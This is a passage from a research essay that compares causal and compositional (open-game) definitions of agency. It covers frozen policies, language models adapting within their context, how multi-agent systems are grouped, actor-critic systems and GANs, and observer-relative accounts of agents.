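The part that Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the agent in this diagram does the acting, but the table and the update rule do the adapting. An agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense would have to include all three. (Elsewhere in the paper, "agent" has its usual wider meaning in reinforcement learning, which includes the value estimates and any internal model of the world.)

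Some methods learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded experiences. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto represent this with an environment that ignores the agent's action and returns a recorded action and its result. If the cheese moves after the recording, offline training will produce "go right" again, and the program will succeed 30% of the time. Retraining restores the 70% success rate only if it uses new data, so the creation process counts as an agent only if it includes collecting the data.

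In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) tries to connect the learning process to the finished agent. He compares two causal graphs of the slot-machine program from *Discovering Agents* to Dennett's stances. The graph that shows each round separately corresponds to the physical stance, which explains a system by its physical workings. The condensed graph, which has an arrow from the payout setting to the policy, corresponds to the intentional stance, which explains a system by beliefs and desires.

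The goal appears in the stable behaviour that the updates lead to, not in any individual update. Ånestrand develops one type of model for the learning process and derives from it a second type, which describes the stable behaviour without referring to any particular time step. Only some models of the second type describe agents, since a process can become stable without pursuing a goal.

### Language models adapt without new weights

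Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and because one can easily tell them so in words. One can also tell a language model this in words, so the argument about frozen policies doesn't settle whether a language model with fixed weights is an agent.

The answer depends largely on how the analyst represents the prompt in the graph. Suppose a frozen program reads a note saying which side usually has the cheese, and goes there. If the note is an observation, the program has one fixed decision rule, "follow the note". If the note is how the program learns of a mechanism intervention, its rule is "go right" before the cheese's usual side changes and "go left" afterwards. The program finds the cheese 70% of the time under either reading.

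A further experiment would make the notes false. The program would then succeed only 30% of the time, however long it played. A different program that compared the notes with its own results could learn to do the opposite of what was written in them.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested what happens when language models are told that their success will have different consequences. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the researchers fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. In the main experiment, each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of three other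 language models compared pairs of entries without seeing which outcomes had been promised.

| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |
| "you are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when urged to, so they had room to improve, but offering them an outcome they preferred made no difference. In causal terms, the outcome behaved like a utility when the models chose between outcomes directly, but not when they wrote.

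The models wrote worse when winning would do harm, as an agent trying to prevent the harm would. But the comparison prompts mentioned no sponsor, so the models may just have been reacting to unpleasant subject matter. An experimenter could check this with a version of the second cutting test, telling the models that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause whoever wins, which would remove any reason to write badly. Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals, so 40.5% probably understates how much the models' behaviour changed.

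Models can also learn of a change from its results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes an experiment much like moving the cheese. It tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. For 50 rounds, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%. Then the odds swapped, so a player that stayed with the first machine would see its success rate fall to 20%. Centaur moved away from the first machine only weakly and inconsistently, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

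*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests models that carry out computer tasks through text commands, comparing how they perform when they are told about a change in their environment and when they have to discover it. The changes affected things the models might take for granted, such as which version of a program was installed. When the models weren't told, performance fell consistently, and those that did better on the unchanged tasks were not reliably better at adapting. Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) likewise found that information about how an environment works is critical in complex settings where a model's earlier knowledge fails.

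An experimenter who changes the world without telling the system could therefore miss an agent that would have adapted if told. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that, in behavioural measures of goal-directedness, consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

More training doesn't always make a model more adaptable. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task in a prompt and kept everything else the same, so that the action recorded in the original run was now wrong. The models repeated the old action more often as fine-tuning went on. The experiment changed what the models were supposed to achieve, not the effects of their actions, but a model that increasingly ignores its instructions is becoming more like the program that always goes right.

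*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) directly compares adaptation within the context (the text a model takes as input) with changes to the weights. On its four benchmarks, models that kept records of earlier attempts in their context succeeded more often and left far fewer tasks unfinished than the frozen baseline. One method of updating the weights also raised success on all four, while another had mixed effects.

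*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) objects that reasoning over a temporary context isn't continual learning, because it doesn't persistently update the system. Unless an external memory carries notes from one attempt to the next, the adaptation ends when the context does. Such a system can still be an agent under the causal definition, which requires only that the policy respond to the change, but the system that adapts is the model together with its context. In compositional terms, a modeller could treat the context as the parameter and the rule for adding to it as the controller, since the parameters of a lens don't have to be weights.

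### Dangerous policies that don't adapt

A frozen policy can do harm even if it fails the causal test for being an agent. Suppose the cheese belongs to someone else. The frozen program takes the cheese 70% of the time in the world where it trained, as often as a program that can still learn. Frozen policies can also be much more flexible than this one. A program that had trained in many different worlds and could smell cheese might follow the smell wherever it led, using one fixed rule.

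Kenton and colleagues give a partial answer. They say that for detecting goal-directed behaviour, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the policy as well as the policy itself. An analyst who followed this advice would discover that training favoured policies that get cheese, and would expect the program to take the cheese. But the analyst would have to rerun the training in altered worlds, or know how it would have turned out, which may be impractical for a large model that somebody else trained.

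The distinction is still useful to the owner because it shows how long a countermeasure will last. Moving the cheese reduces thefts from 70% to 30% while the program stays frozen. If the program is retrained on new data, thefts return to 70%.

A fuller reply is that the right unit depends on how long one allows for adaptation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, argue that adaptation comes in degrees. People can respond to cold weather at once by dressing more warmly, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve a thicker coat. They suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by intervening on mechanisms at different timescales. Applied to the examples here, this gives different units for different lengths of time:

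| Time allowed | What adapts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one conversation | a language model and its context | it works around a changed tool after hearing about it |
| one training run | a program and its training | it goes left after the cheese has moved |
| one redesign | a thermostat and its designers | the new model switches the other way |
| many generations | a species | it grows warmer fur |

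Dennett's scale of agents runs from those that adapt only by evolving to those that learn from others. MacDermott and colleagues think language models probably belong at the top, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from human writing during training.

The drawback of this reply is that almost anything people maintain will adapt if one waits long enough. If a plumber put the rock in the pipe and would fetch a bigger one when the pipe was widened, the rock and the plumber together would pass the test. The definition would still exclude a rock that rolled in by accident, but readers no longer learn much from the word "agent" alone, so an analyst also needs to report what adapted and how long it took. For example, a language model that ignores a change throughout one conversation may respond to it after the developer's next round of training, which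 one could not predict from tests confined to single conversations.

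## How does each framework decide whether there is one agent or several?

In the causal framework, two decisions belong to the same agent if experiments show that they serve the same utility. In compositional game theory, they belong to the same player if the modeller assigns them to the same player. The two rules give the same answers in the prisoner's dilemma but different ones when separate agents want the same thing.

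### Colouring by terminal edges

Algorithm 2 gives one colour to all decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges, whichever way the edges point. So an agent's decisions don't have to influence one another, as long as terminal edges connect them through their utilities.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a program that acts twice and whose actions a human can override. Both of its decision rules respond to the mechanism of a single utility, so both decisions get the same colour. The rules also respond to how the human overrides the program, but only because overriding affects the utility. The arrows for this second response aren't terminal edges, so they don't affect the colouring.

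Suppose instead that a mouse looks for cheese in the morning and chooses between two water bowls in the evening, and that neither choice affects the result of the other. No chain of terminal edges joins the two decisions, so the algorithm counts two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this because one agent could reason about such decisions separately, and they see no way for an experiment to show whether one agent or two had made them. Part of the first assumption of Theorem 1 is therefore that independent decisions belong to separate agents.

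The colours also depend on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues object that the method assumes some variables represent the agents' utilities, and that it can go badly wrong without them. For example, two agents may have opposite preferences about the number of bicycles in the world. If the graph includes that number but neither agent's utility, both decision rules respond to the mechanism of that one variable, and the algorithm gives the two opponents the same colour.

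### Regrouping players

An open game has whatever players the modeller gives it. If a modeller joins two arenas end to end, each with two firms as players, the result has four players, even if the same two firms are meant to play both rounds. Capucci and colleagues deal with this by regrouping. The modeller supplies a function r that assigns each old player p to a new player q. The new player's strategy set is then the product of the strategy sets of all the old players assigned to it:

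(r∗Ω)_q = ∏ Ω_p, taken over every p with r(p) = q

The same formula applies to rewards. In the example, r sends both copies of each firm to a single firm, which now has a strategy for each round and a reward from each round. Regrouping adds no strategies and removes none. (If r assigns nobody to a new player, that player has exactly one strategy and no influence on the game. Capucci and colleagues call it a dummy player.)

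Regrouping doesn't always change the outcome. A mouse that wants the most cheese and water in total does best by getting the most cheese in the morning and the most water in the evening, which is also what two separate mice would do. The causal method can't distinguish one mouse from two, but that does little harm here. Regrouping matters when a decision affects a reward that used to belong to another agent.

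### The prisoner's dilemma with two players and with one

Suppose Ann and Ben are the prisoners, and give the game its more familiar payoffs, with Ann's listed first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann and Ben each maximise their own payoff, Ann defects whatever Ben does, because defecting gives her 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Ben. The Nash product of their two selection functions therefore selects only mutual defection.

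Now suppose a gang boss makes both choices. Regrouping gives the boss four strategies and a pair of rewards, such as (5, 0). The boss can't maximise a pair, so the modeller adds a lens that passes the strategies forward unchanged and sums the rewards on their way back. The total is 6 if both prisoners cooperate, 5 if exactly one defects, and 2 if both defect, so the boss has both cooperate.

Capucci and colleagues use this example in their paper on categorical cybernetics to show what separating players from arenas achieves. They describe the boss in two equivalent ways. The modeller can put the addition into the arena and give the boss an ordinary argmax, or leave the arena unchanged and give the boss a selection function that maximises the total.

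But regrouping alone doesn't produce cooperation. Suppose the boss gives Ann's payoff a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 to the boss, and having only Ann defect is worth 5w, since Ben gets 0. If w is above 0.6, the boss has Ann defect and Ben cooperate.

### Running the causal test on both arrangements

In the causal graph, arrows run from each prisoner's choice to both payoffs. The experimenter changes the mechanism of Ben's payoff, holds everything else fixed, including Ben's rule, and checks whether the rule for Ann's choice changes. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that Ann's rule doesn't change if each player maximises their own payoff, and that this holds for any game with two players and two options each. The other half of the comparison, with the boss, is a new, unpublished derivation from the definitions.

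Hold Ben's choice at cooperation and announce that Ben's payoff will be 0 whatever happens.

| Who makes Ann's choice | Ben is paid as usual | Ben always gets 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, for her own payoff | defect (5 against 3) | defect (5 against 3) |
| the boss, for the total | cooperate (6 against 5) | defect (5 against 3) |

Ann's behaviour doesn't change, and no other change to Ben's payoff would affect it. The only terminal edge into Ann's rule comes from her own payoff, and the only one into Ben's comes from his, so the algorithm finds two agents.

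The boss does respond, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of Ben's payoff to the rule for Ann's choice. The arrow passes both cutting tests, because Ben's payoff has no further effects to remove, and the boss would have no reason to change Ann's choice if it affected neither payoff. By the same argument, terminal edges run from both payoffs to both rules. These edges connect all four variables, so the algorithm finds one agent. The experiments therefore give the same grouping that a compositional modeller would have stipulated.

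But suppose Ann and Ben are still separate people and each wants to maximise the total. Ann then cooperates when Ben is paid as usual and defects when he always gets 0. Every entry in the table is the same as for the boss, so the algorithm reports one agent, although there are two.

### Agents that share a utility

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this failure and illustrate it with an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human. Only the human knows what the human wants, but the robot can learn something about it by watching the human act. Each acts twice, and all four actions affect a single utility they share. All four decision rules respond to the mechanism of this utility, so Algorithm 2 colours the human and the robot as one agent.

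The merged diagram still shows that the robot's decisions don't depend directly on the human's preferences. But it makes the human and robot look like one agent that keeps forgetting its own preferences. An analyst would probably miss the model's main point, that the robot has to work out what somebody else wants.

Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct but the colouring is wrong. They suggest using a condition called sufficient recall, which requires that an agent's decision rules don't depend on one another in a circle. In an assistance game, the decision rules do form a circle, because how the human should act depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human acts. A circle might therefore be a sign of two agents.

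This repair would create a new problem in the prisoner's dilemma. The boss makes Ann's and Ben's choices at the same time, so neither choice can respond to the other. For some payoffs, the best rule for Ann's choice depends on the rule for Ben's, and vice versa. These dependencies also form a circle, so an algorithm that split agents wherever it found a circle would split the boss in two. The modeller could prevent this by drawing both choices as one variable with four values, but would first have to decide that the choices belong together.

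### Could an experiment show the difference?

The number of players can matter even when their interests are identical. In Capucci and colleagues' game with three decisions, choosing left at every decision stops being an equilibrium when one player makes both the first and third decisions.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a smaller example. Two agents each choose left or right and share a utility, which is 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right and 0 otherwise. Both going left is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would reduce the utility from 1 to 0. Both going right is also an equilibrium. A single agent that made both choices would always choose right for both.

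Algorithm 1 can't distinguish two partners from a single agent that makes both choices, because it tests one decision rule at a time while holding the other fixed. If the experimenter fixes one choice at left, the best option for the other is left, whether that choice belongs to a partner or to the same agent. The best option is also the same in both arrangements for every other setting, provided that ties are broken in the same way. Both arrangements therefore produce the same mechanised graph, and no colouring rule that uses only the graph can assign them different numbers of agents. A condition like sufficient recall could change the number for both arrangements but couldn't make the two numbers differ.

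Another reason the difference doesn't show up in *Discovering Agents* is that Kenton and colleagues assume in the mathematical appendix that each model's equations have exactly one solution. In this example, the equations for two agents have two solutions, while those for a single agent have one.

An experimenter can run a better test by leaving both rules free. The experimenter raises the utility of both going left to 3, waits until the system settles there, then lowers it back to 1 and makes sure that information about the change reaches the whole system. A single maximiser then switches to both going right, whereas two maximisers that each take the other's behaviour as given keep going left. If the system keeps going left, it isn't a single maximiser in control of both choices.

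If the system moves, the result is harder to interpret, because two agents could have reached the better outcome by talking to each other or by reasoning without talking. Jørgensen and colleagues define first mover rationality, in which an agent assumes that the others will adapt to whatever it does. Two such agents both go right because each expects the other to follow, and the model with one agent then describes the pair exactly.

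The experimenter could also tell only one part of the system about the change, using the kind of selective intervention that Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge describe. A single agent could then use the information in both decisions, but so could two agents that communicate by radio. These experiments show whether decisions are coordinated and whether information is shared, and two agents with the same goal can match a single agent on both. The results may be all an analyst needs to predict what the system will do, but they aren't enough for deciding whom to correct or switch off, since removing one of two agents leaves the other running.

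### The actor and the critic

The actor and critic in an actor-critic system have different utilities, but the whole system behaves as though it had a goal that neither of them has. Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version, which we can set in the mouse's world with the original ice and cheese. S is the square where the mouse ends up, and R is the reward, 1 for cheese and 0 for none.

- The actor chooses a side, A.
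- The critic produces Q, a list that contains an estimated reward for each side.
- The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the side that the actor chose.
- The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which penalises it for estimates that differ from the reward.

The arrows are A → S → R → W, A → Y, Q → Y and Y → W. The critic does best if it estimates the average reward for each action, which is 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. The actor then goes right. The actor's goal is a high estimate and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither has the goal of getting cheese.

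If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, but holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right because the estimate for right is still 0.70. There is therefore no arrow to the actor's rule from the mechanism of the reward or from that of the ice. The critic responds to both. If the experimenter lets it update, its estimates become 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left, and the actor switches sides, so the cheese's position affects the actor only through the critic.

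The terminal edges run from Y's mechanism to the actor's rule and from W's mechanism to the critic's rule. These edges share no variable, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

An experiment can refute the mistaken diagram that Christiano described, in which the actor's choice is a chance variable. The experiment keeps the estimates at 0.70 and 0.30 but rewards the actor for choosing an action with a low estimate, so that Y = 1 − Q(A). The actor then goes left, which shows that its choice is a decision.

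Drawing the actor as an agent corrects the diagram, but it doesn't by itself correct the conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. The critic's path to its utility is Q → Y → W and the actor's is A → Y, and neither includes the mouse's position or the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that an analyst who applied the single-agent test to the actor and the critic in turn would find that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. Kenton and colleagues therefore call for a concept of incentives that captures the influence the actor and critic exert together.

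The paper also gives a coarser graph, which leaves out Q, Y and W and keeps only A → S → R. This graph is the same as the original graph of the mouse and contains one agent, whose utility is the reward. The position and the reward now lie on the path from the agent's decision to its utility, so the analyst correctly concludes that the system has a reason to influence both.

Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved that this coarser graph describes the same system, which Kenton and colleagues had not done. The critic's estimate for each action equals the average reward from that action. The actor takes the action with the higher estimate, so it takes the one with the higher average reward, as the single agent would. This holds for every setting of the ice and the cheese.

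The proof assumes that the critic estimates both sides correctly, including a side the actor never visits. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because W depends only on the estimate for the side the actor chose. Suppose the cheese has moved to the left, so the true averages are 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left, but the critic estimates 0.30 for right and 0.20 for left. The actor goes right, where the critic's estimate is accurate. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is in equilibrium, even though the single agent in the coarse graph would go left. The game with a shared utility has the same kind of extra equilibrium. Engineers avoid it by making the actor try each action from time to time.

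The coarse graph also can't be used to answer questions about the parts it leaves out. The detailed graph correctly predicts that the actor will change sides if someone swaps the critic's two estimates, but the coarse graph can't represent that swap because it has no critic.

In a compositional model, regrouping the actor and the critic into one player and adding up their utilities gives a different agent from the single one in the coarse graph. The new player chooses both the side and the estimates, and its total utility is Y + W. If it goes right and accurately estimates 0.70, it gets 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, where 0.21 is the average squared error. If it goes right and estimates 1, the average squared error rises to 0.30, but it gets 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. It therefore inflates its estimates. To obtain the coarse graph's agent, the modeller must also replace the two utilities with the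 reward itself.

### One network in two places

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator gives each image a score that should be low if the image looks real. In Capucci and colleagues' diagram of the whole system, the discriminator appears twice, once applied to a generated image and once to a real one.

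If the two copies had separate weights, they would be two players, and neither would have to learn anything about images. The copy that saw only generated images could give everything a high cost, and the copy that saw only real ones could give everything a low cost. Capucci and colleagues therefore tie the copies together with a lens, which sends the same weights forward to both and adds up the changes that come back. If the generated image alone would raise a weight by 0.3 and the real image alone would lower it by 0.1, the shared weight rises by 0.2.

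Tying two choices together restricts a player more than regrouping them does. The boss in the prisoner's dilemma can have Ann defect and Ben cooperate, and a boss who cared only about Ann's payoff would do so. If the modeller ties the two choices, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Ann gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so even a player that cares only about her payoff cooperates. The same reasoning would apply to two copies of one program that had to behave identically.

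In the slides for a 2021 talk, Capucci and colleagues use tying to model repeated games in which a firm plays the same strategy in every round. They note that "agency is non-local": the tie can connect parts of the arena that are far apart, so a modeller can't build such a game just by joining smaller games together.

Tied copies don't fit easily into a mechanised causal graph, because Algorithm 1 has to vary one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and two copies that share weights can't be varied separately. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables whose values never rule one another out, so the discriminator should appear as one variable that represents its whole way of judging images. The critic's list of estimates, Q, is likewise a single variable.

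The generator and the discriminator both learn from the cost of the generated image, which the generator tries to lower and the discriminator tries to raise. If this cost is the only payoff variable in the graph, Algorithm 2 gives both networks the same colour, as it does with the two agents who disagree about bicycles. The analyst can separate them by adding a utility for each network downstream of the cost. In the open game, they are already separate because the modeller attaches gradient descent to the generator's weights and gradient ascent to the discriminator's.

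## Is agency a property of the system or of the model?

Capucci and colleagues say that agency is a property of the model, not of the system. Kenton and colleagues propose experiments on the system, but grant that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. The two positions are similar because in both frameworks the modeller's choices affect what counts as an agent, but once the modeller has made those choices, observations can still show that the description is wrong.

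### Parameters and inputs

The remark by Capucci and colleagues has a mathematical basis. A parametrised function from X to Y is an ordinary function that takes two inputs, a parameter and an element of X, and returns an element of Y. Calling one input a parameter affects how a modeller draws the function and joins it to others, but it doesn't change the function.

The mouse's position is a function of the side it chose and the state of the ice. A modeller would normally treat the choice as the parameter and attach a player to it, but could equally treat the state of the ice as the parameter and the choice as an input. The function alone therefore does not determine that the mouse is a player and the ice a component.

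If a modeller makes the ice a player, it might set p to maximise the mouse's chance of finding cheese. When the mouse goes right and q = 0.9, that chance is 0.1 + 0.8p, so the ice would choose p = 1. The real ice has p = 0.75, so this model is wrong. The modeller could correct it by giving the ice a selection function that accepts only 0.75, whatever the payoffs, but the model would then give the same predictions as one that treats the ice as a fixed component. So the function doesn't determine where the players go, but the system's behaviour limits which players fit there.

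### The choice of variables

In the thermometer example from *Discovering Agents*, the variables are a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the readings are correct. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if it leaves out correctness instead. In the second case, the designer would still change the blueprint if the builder started reading blueprints the wrong way round, and the model contains no further effect of the thermometer that could explain the change. Getting the right thermometer therefore looks like the designer's ultimate goal.

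| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | decision | chance | utility |
| no blueprint | (absent) | decision | utility |
| no correctness | decision | utility | (absent) |

The thermometer can be labelled a decision, a utility or a chance variable, depending on the model. Kenton and colleagues deny that this is a contradiction, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between models with and without the blueprint. If a model leaves out a decision variable, the decision label moves to that variable's effects, and if it leaves out a utility variable, the utility label moves to that variable's causes. But the modeller can't choose the labels freely. Someone who left out the blueprint and called the thermometer a chance variable would be mistaken, since the designer would have produced a different thermometer for users who expected Fahrenheit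 instead of Celsius.

Kenton and colleagues say that coarse-graining, or describing a system in less detail, may also affect whether the method finds agents at all. In the discussion of their online summary, one of them expected that at least one agent would remain after coarse-graining, though the number of agents might change, as it does for the actor and critic.

The mouse example partly supports this expectation. Algorithm 2 still finds one agent if the modeller leaves out any one of the choice, the position and the meal. But it finds no agent if the modeller records only whether the mouse left the middle square and whether it found cheese. The mouse always leaves the middle square, so the first variable never responds to where the cheese is. The mouse's choice of side is hidden in the mechanism of the second variable, which has no further effects to adapt for. So the expectation can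 fail when a model is too coarse to show which option the agent took.

Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should represent things the modeller is concerned about, and that it should be clear how to measure and change each one, including mechanisms. This would rule out some bad models, but all three models of the thermometer seem to pass.

### Does the method find agents or only describe them?

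Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary, denied that they had a valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. He thought they kept switching between simulations, where somebody has specified every mechanism and can change it, and the real world, where people often have to guess at a mechanism from the behaviour of the variable it governs.

Leventov argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. An arrow from such a mechanism to its variable would point the wrong way, because the modeller's belief about the mechanism comes from observing the variable. He would put the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese in the mouse's brain and draw arrows to them from the mouse's position and its meals.

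That is a reasonable way to represent what the mouse believes, but the slipperiness of the ice does not depend on those beliefs. An experimenter can salt the floor, and the mouse will then slip less often whatever it believes. Leventov's objection is stronger for mechanisms that nobody knows how to change, such as a person's tastes, but the modelling advice already excludes these. Leventov agreed with the advice but thought it contradicted much of the rest of the paper.

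He also objected to treating decision rules as fixed within a single round. People can change a rule after one surprising event, and others who know this will take it into account. The graph would then need an arrow from an ordinary event to a decision rule. Algorithm 1 doesn't permit such arrows, so it would stop and report that the system isn't a mechanised structural causal model. The failure would at least be visible, but it would affect the sort of reflective agent that safety researchers worry about most.

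A co-author of the paper wrote in the same discussion that its main value was conceptual and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed. When a reader pointed out that the paper discusses experiments, empirical data and real systems, the co-author conceded that the wording had been slightly too strong. The co-author explained that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but that it helps to know which experiment would settle the matter in principle.

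This makes agency less of a discovery than the title *Discovering Agents* suggests. But agency is still more than a way of speaking, because an experiment that someone could run in principle could show that the modeller is wrong.

### The intentional stance

Dennett gives the observer a larger role. He holds that whether to take the physical or the intentional stance towards something depends on which is more useful for predicting what it does.

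Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it usually acts to achieve. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives the two kinds of description equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions. The averages are weighted by how plausible the observer found each description at the start.

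A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is very complicated to describe as a device but simple to describe as an agent that wants to win. Kenton and colleagues' test would not usually count that network as an agent unless its training is included.

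Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a simulated object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds were strongly in favour of it being a device.

In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for occasional changes of goal would be almost certain that the object was an agent, while one who assumed that agents never change their goals would be almost certain that it was a device. Both would see the same path, so the difference would come entirely from their assumptions.

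Orseau and colleagues conclude that every physical system can be described either way, and that the question is how much sense each description makes to a given observer. But once the observer has settled on the assumptions, they can't choose the answer, and someone who expected the circling object to be an agent would have been wrong.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. (Jonathan Richens worked on both this paper and *Discovering Agents*.) They start from a standard definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They then argue that each part of the definition requires a further choice:

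- **Boundary.** When a person feels their way with a stick, one could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the result depends on the variables in the model.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. More generally, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.
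- **Adaptation.** A program that follows the smell of cheese by a fixed rule goes to different places on different days. It is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a principle for choosing among them to future work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. One can record where the mouse went or only that it moved, but the first is a far better predictor of whether it gets the cheese.

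In physics, speed depends on the frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and neither is the passenger's real speed. There is still a correct answer in each frame, and a rule for converting one speed into the other. The thermometer models also have such a rule, because anyone with the full model can work out what the smaller ones will show, but frames for agency in general don't yet have one.

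Baltieri (2023), in the lecture slides *First-principles definitions of agents*, separates definitions that make agency depend on the observer, such as Orseau and colleagues', from causal definitions that make it intrinsic to the system. He lists independence from the observer as an advantage of the causal definitions, but doubts whether they really have it, since somebody has to choose the variables. This doubt is partly justified because the observer does choose the variables, but the observer does not decide how the system responds to interventions on them.

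### Reading a physical system as an agent

A modeller who writes down an open game has to decide which physical things correspond to the players, and the theory provides no test for this. Other researchers, some of whom also use category theory, have asked when we can interpret a physical system as an agent.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, begin with a machine that has an internal state, receives inputs and produces outputs that depend on its state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world and has to infer it from what it observes. To interpret the machine as solving such a problem, one supplies an imaginary world with hidden states and rewards, along with a map ψ that assigns to each machine state m a belief about the hidden states. The interpretation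 is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an input moves the machine from m to m′, the new belief ψ(m′) is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and that input.
- The machine's output in state m is the best action for someone who holds the belief ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with such an interpretation. In their example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the hidden world is in the first of two states. If the number is 0.5, one possible input raises it to 0.648 and the other lowers it to 0.12, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives. If the second input arrives again, the number drops to about 0.105. This is below 0.1188, the point at which a different action becomes best, and the machine's output changes accordingly. If the second input had moved the machine from 0.5 to 0.2, this interpretation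 would have been wrong.

An interpretation of this kind can fail because of what happens inside the machine, even if all its outputs so far have been right. Open games, by contrast, specify which strategies a player accepts, but not how anything inside the player keeps track of the world.

Biehl and Virgo point out that their approach, unlike the causal one of Kenton and colleagues, doesn't consider how the machine was created. They also don't consider the machine's real surroundings. The machine's beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be true.

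Their definition therefore includes the program that always goes right. One can treat it as a machine with a single state and interpret that state as certainty that right is the better side. In the imaginary world its inputs carry no information, so its belief never has to change. The same approach works for the rock in the pipe, if one counts its size as an output.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system has at least one interpretation as an agent with a goal and beliefs, though that interpretation may be trivial. The interpretation is given by a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The goal is always to make some event happen at least once. The theorist may attribute a goal and beliefs to the system if its behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal if the world were as those beliefs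 describe.

An interpretation can single out one behaviour as uniquely best only if that behaviour is deterministic. For example, tossing a coin between left and right is a best strategy only when both sides are equally good, and then always going right is just as good. (This can fail for systems with limited memory.)

The beliefs the theorist attributes can be odd. Suppose a mouse has two tries at finding cheese that is equally likely to be on either side, and can't tell whether it has succeeded. It goes right and then left, which guarantees success on one of the tries. After the first try, the theorist can describe it as believing that the cheese is on the left, as if it knew it had failed. McGregor and colleagues show that updating beliefs as if the goal hasn't yet been achieved always gives a permissible interpretation. The assumption is harmless because the mouse's next action doesn't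 matter if it has already succeeded.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) supplies the full mathematics. It uses only the system's outward behaviour, whereas Biehl and Virgo's approach also checks the system's internal state. In both approaches, a particular interpretation can be wrong, but everything has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has one.

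### Can observations refute an open game?

In both frameworks, labels depend on a frame, but in the causal framework a label can still be proved wrong within that frame. An analyst who labels the mouse's choice a decision is committed to the claim that the choice would change under suitable interventions, and it might not.

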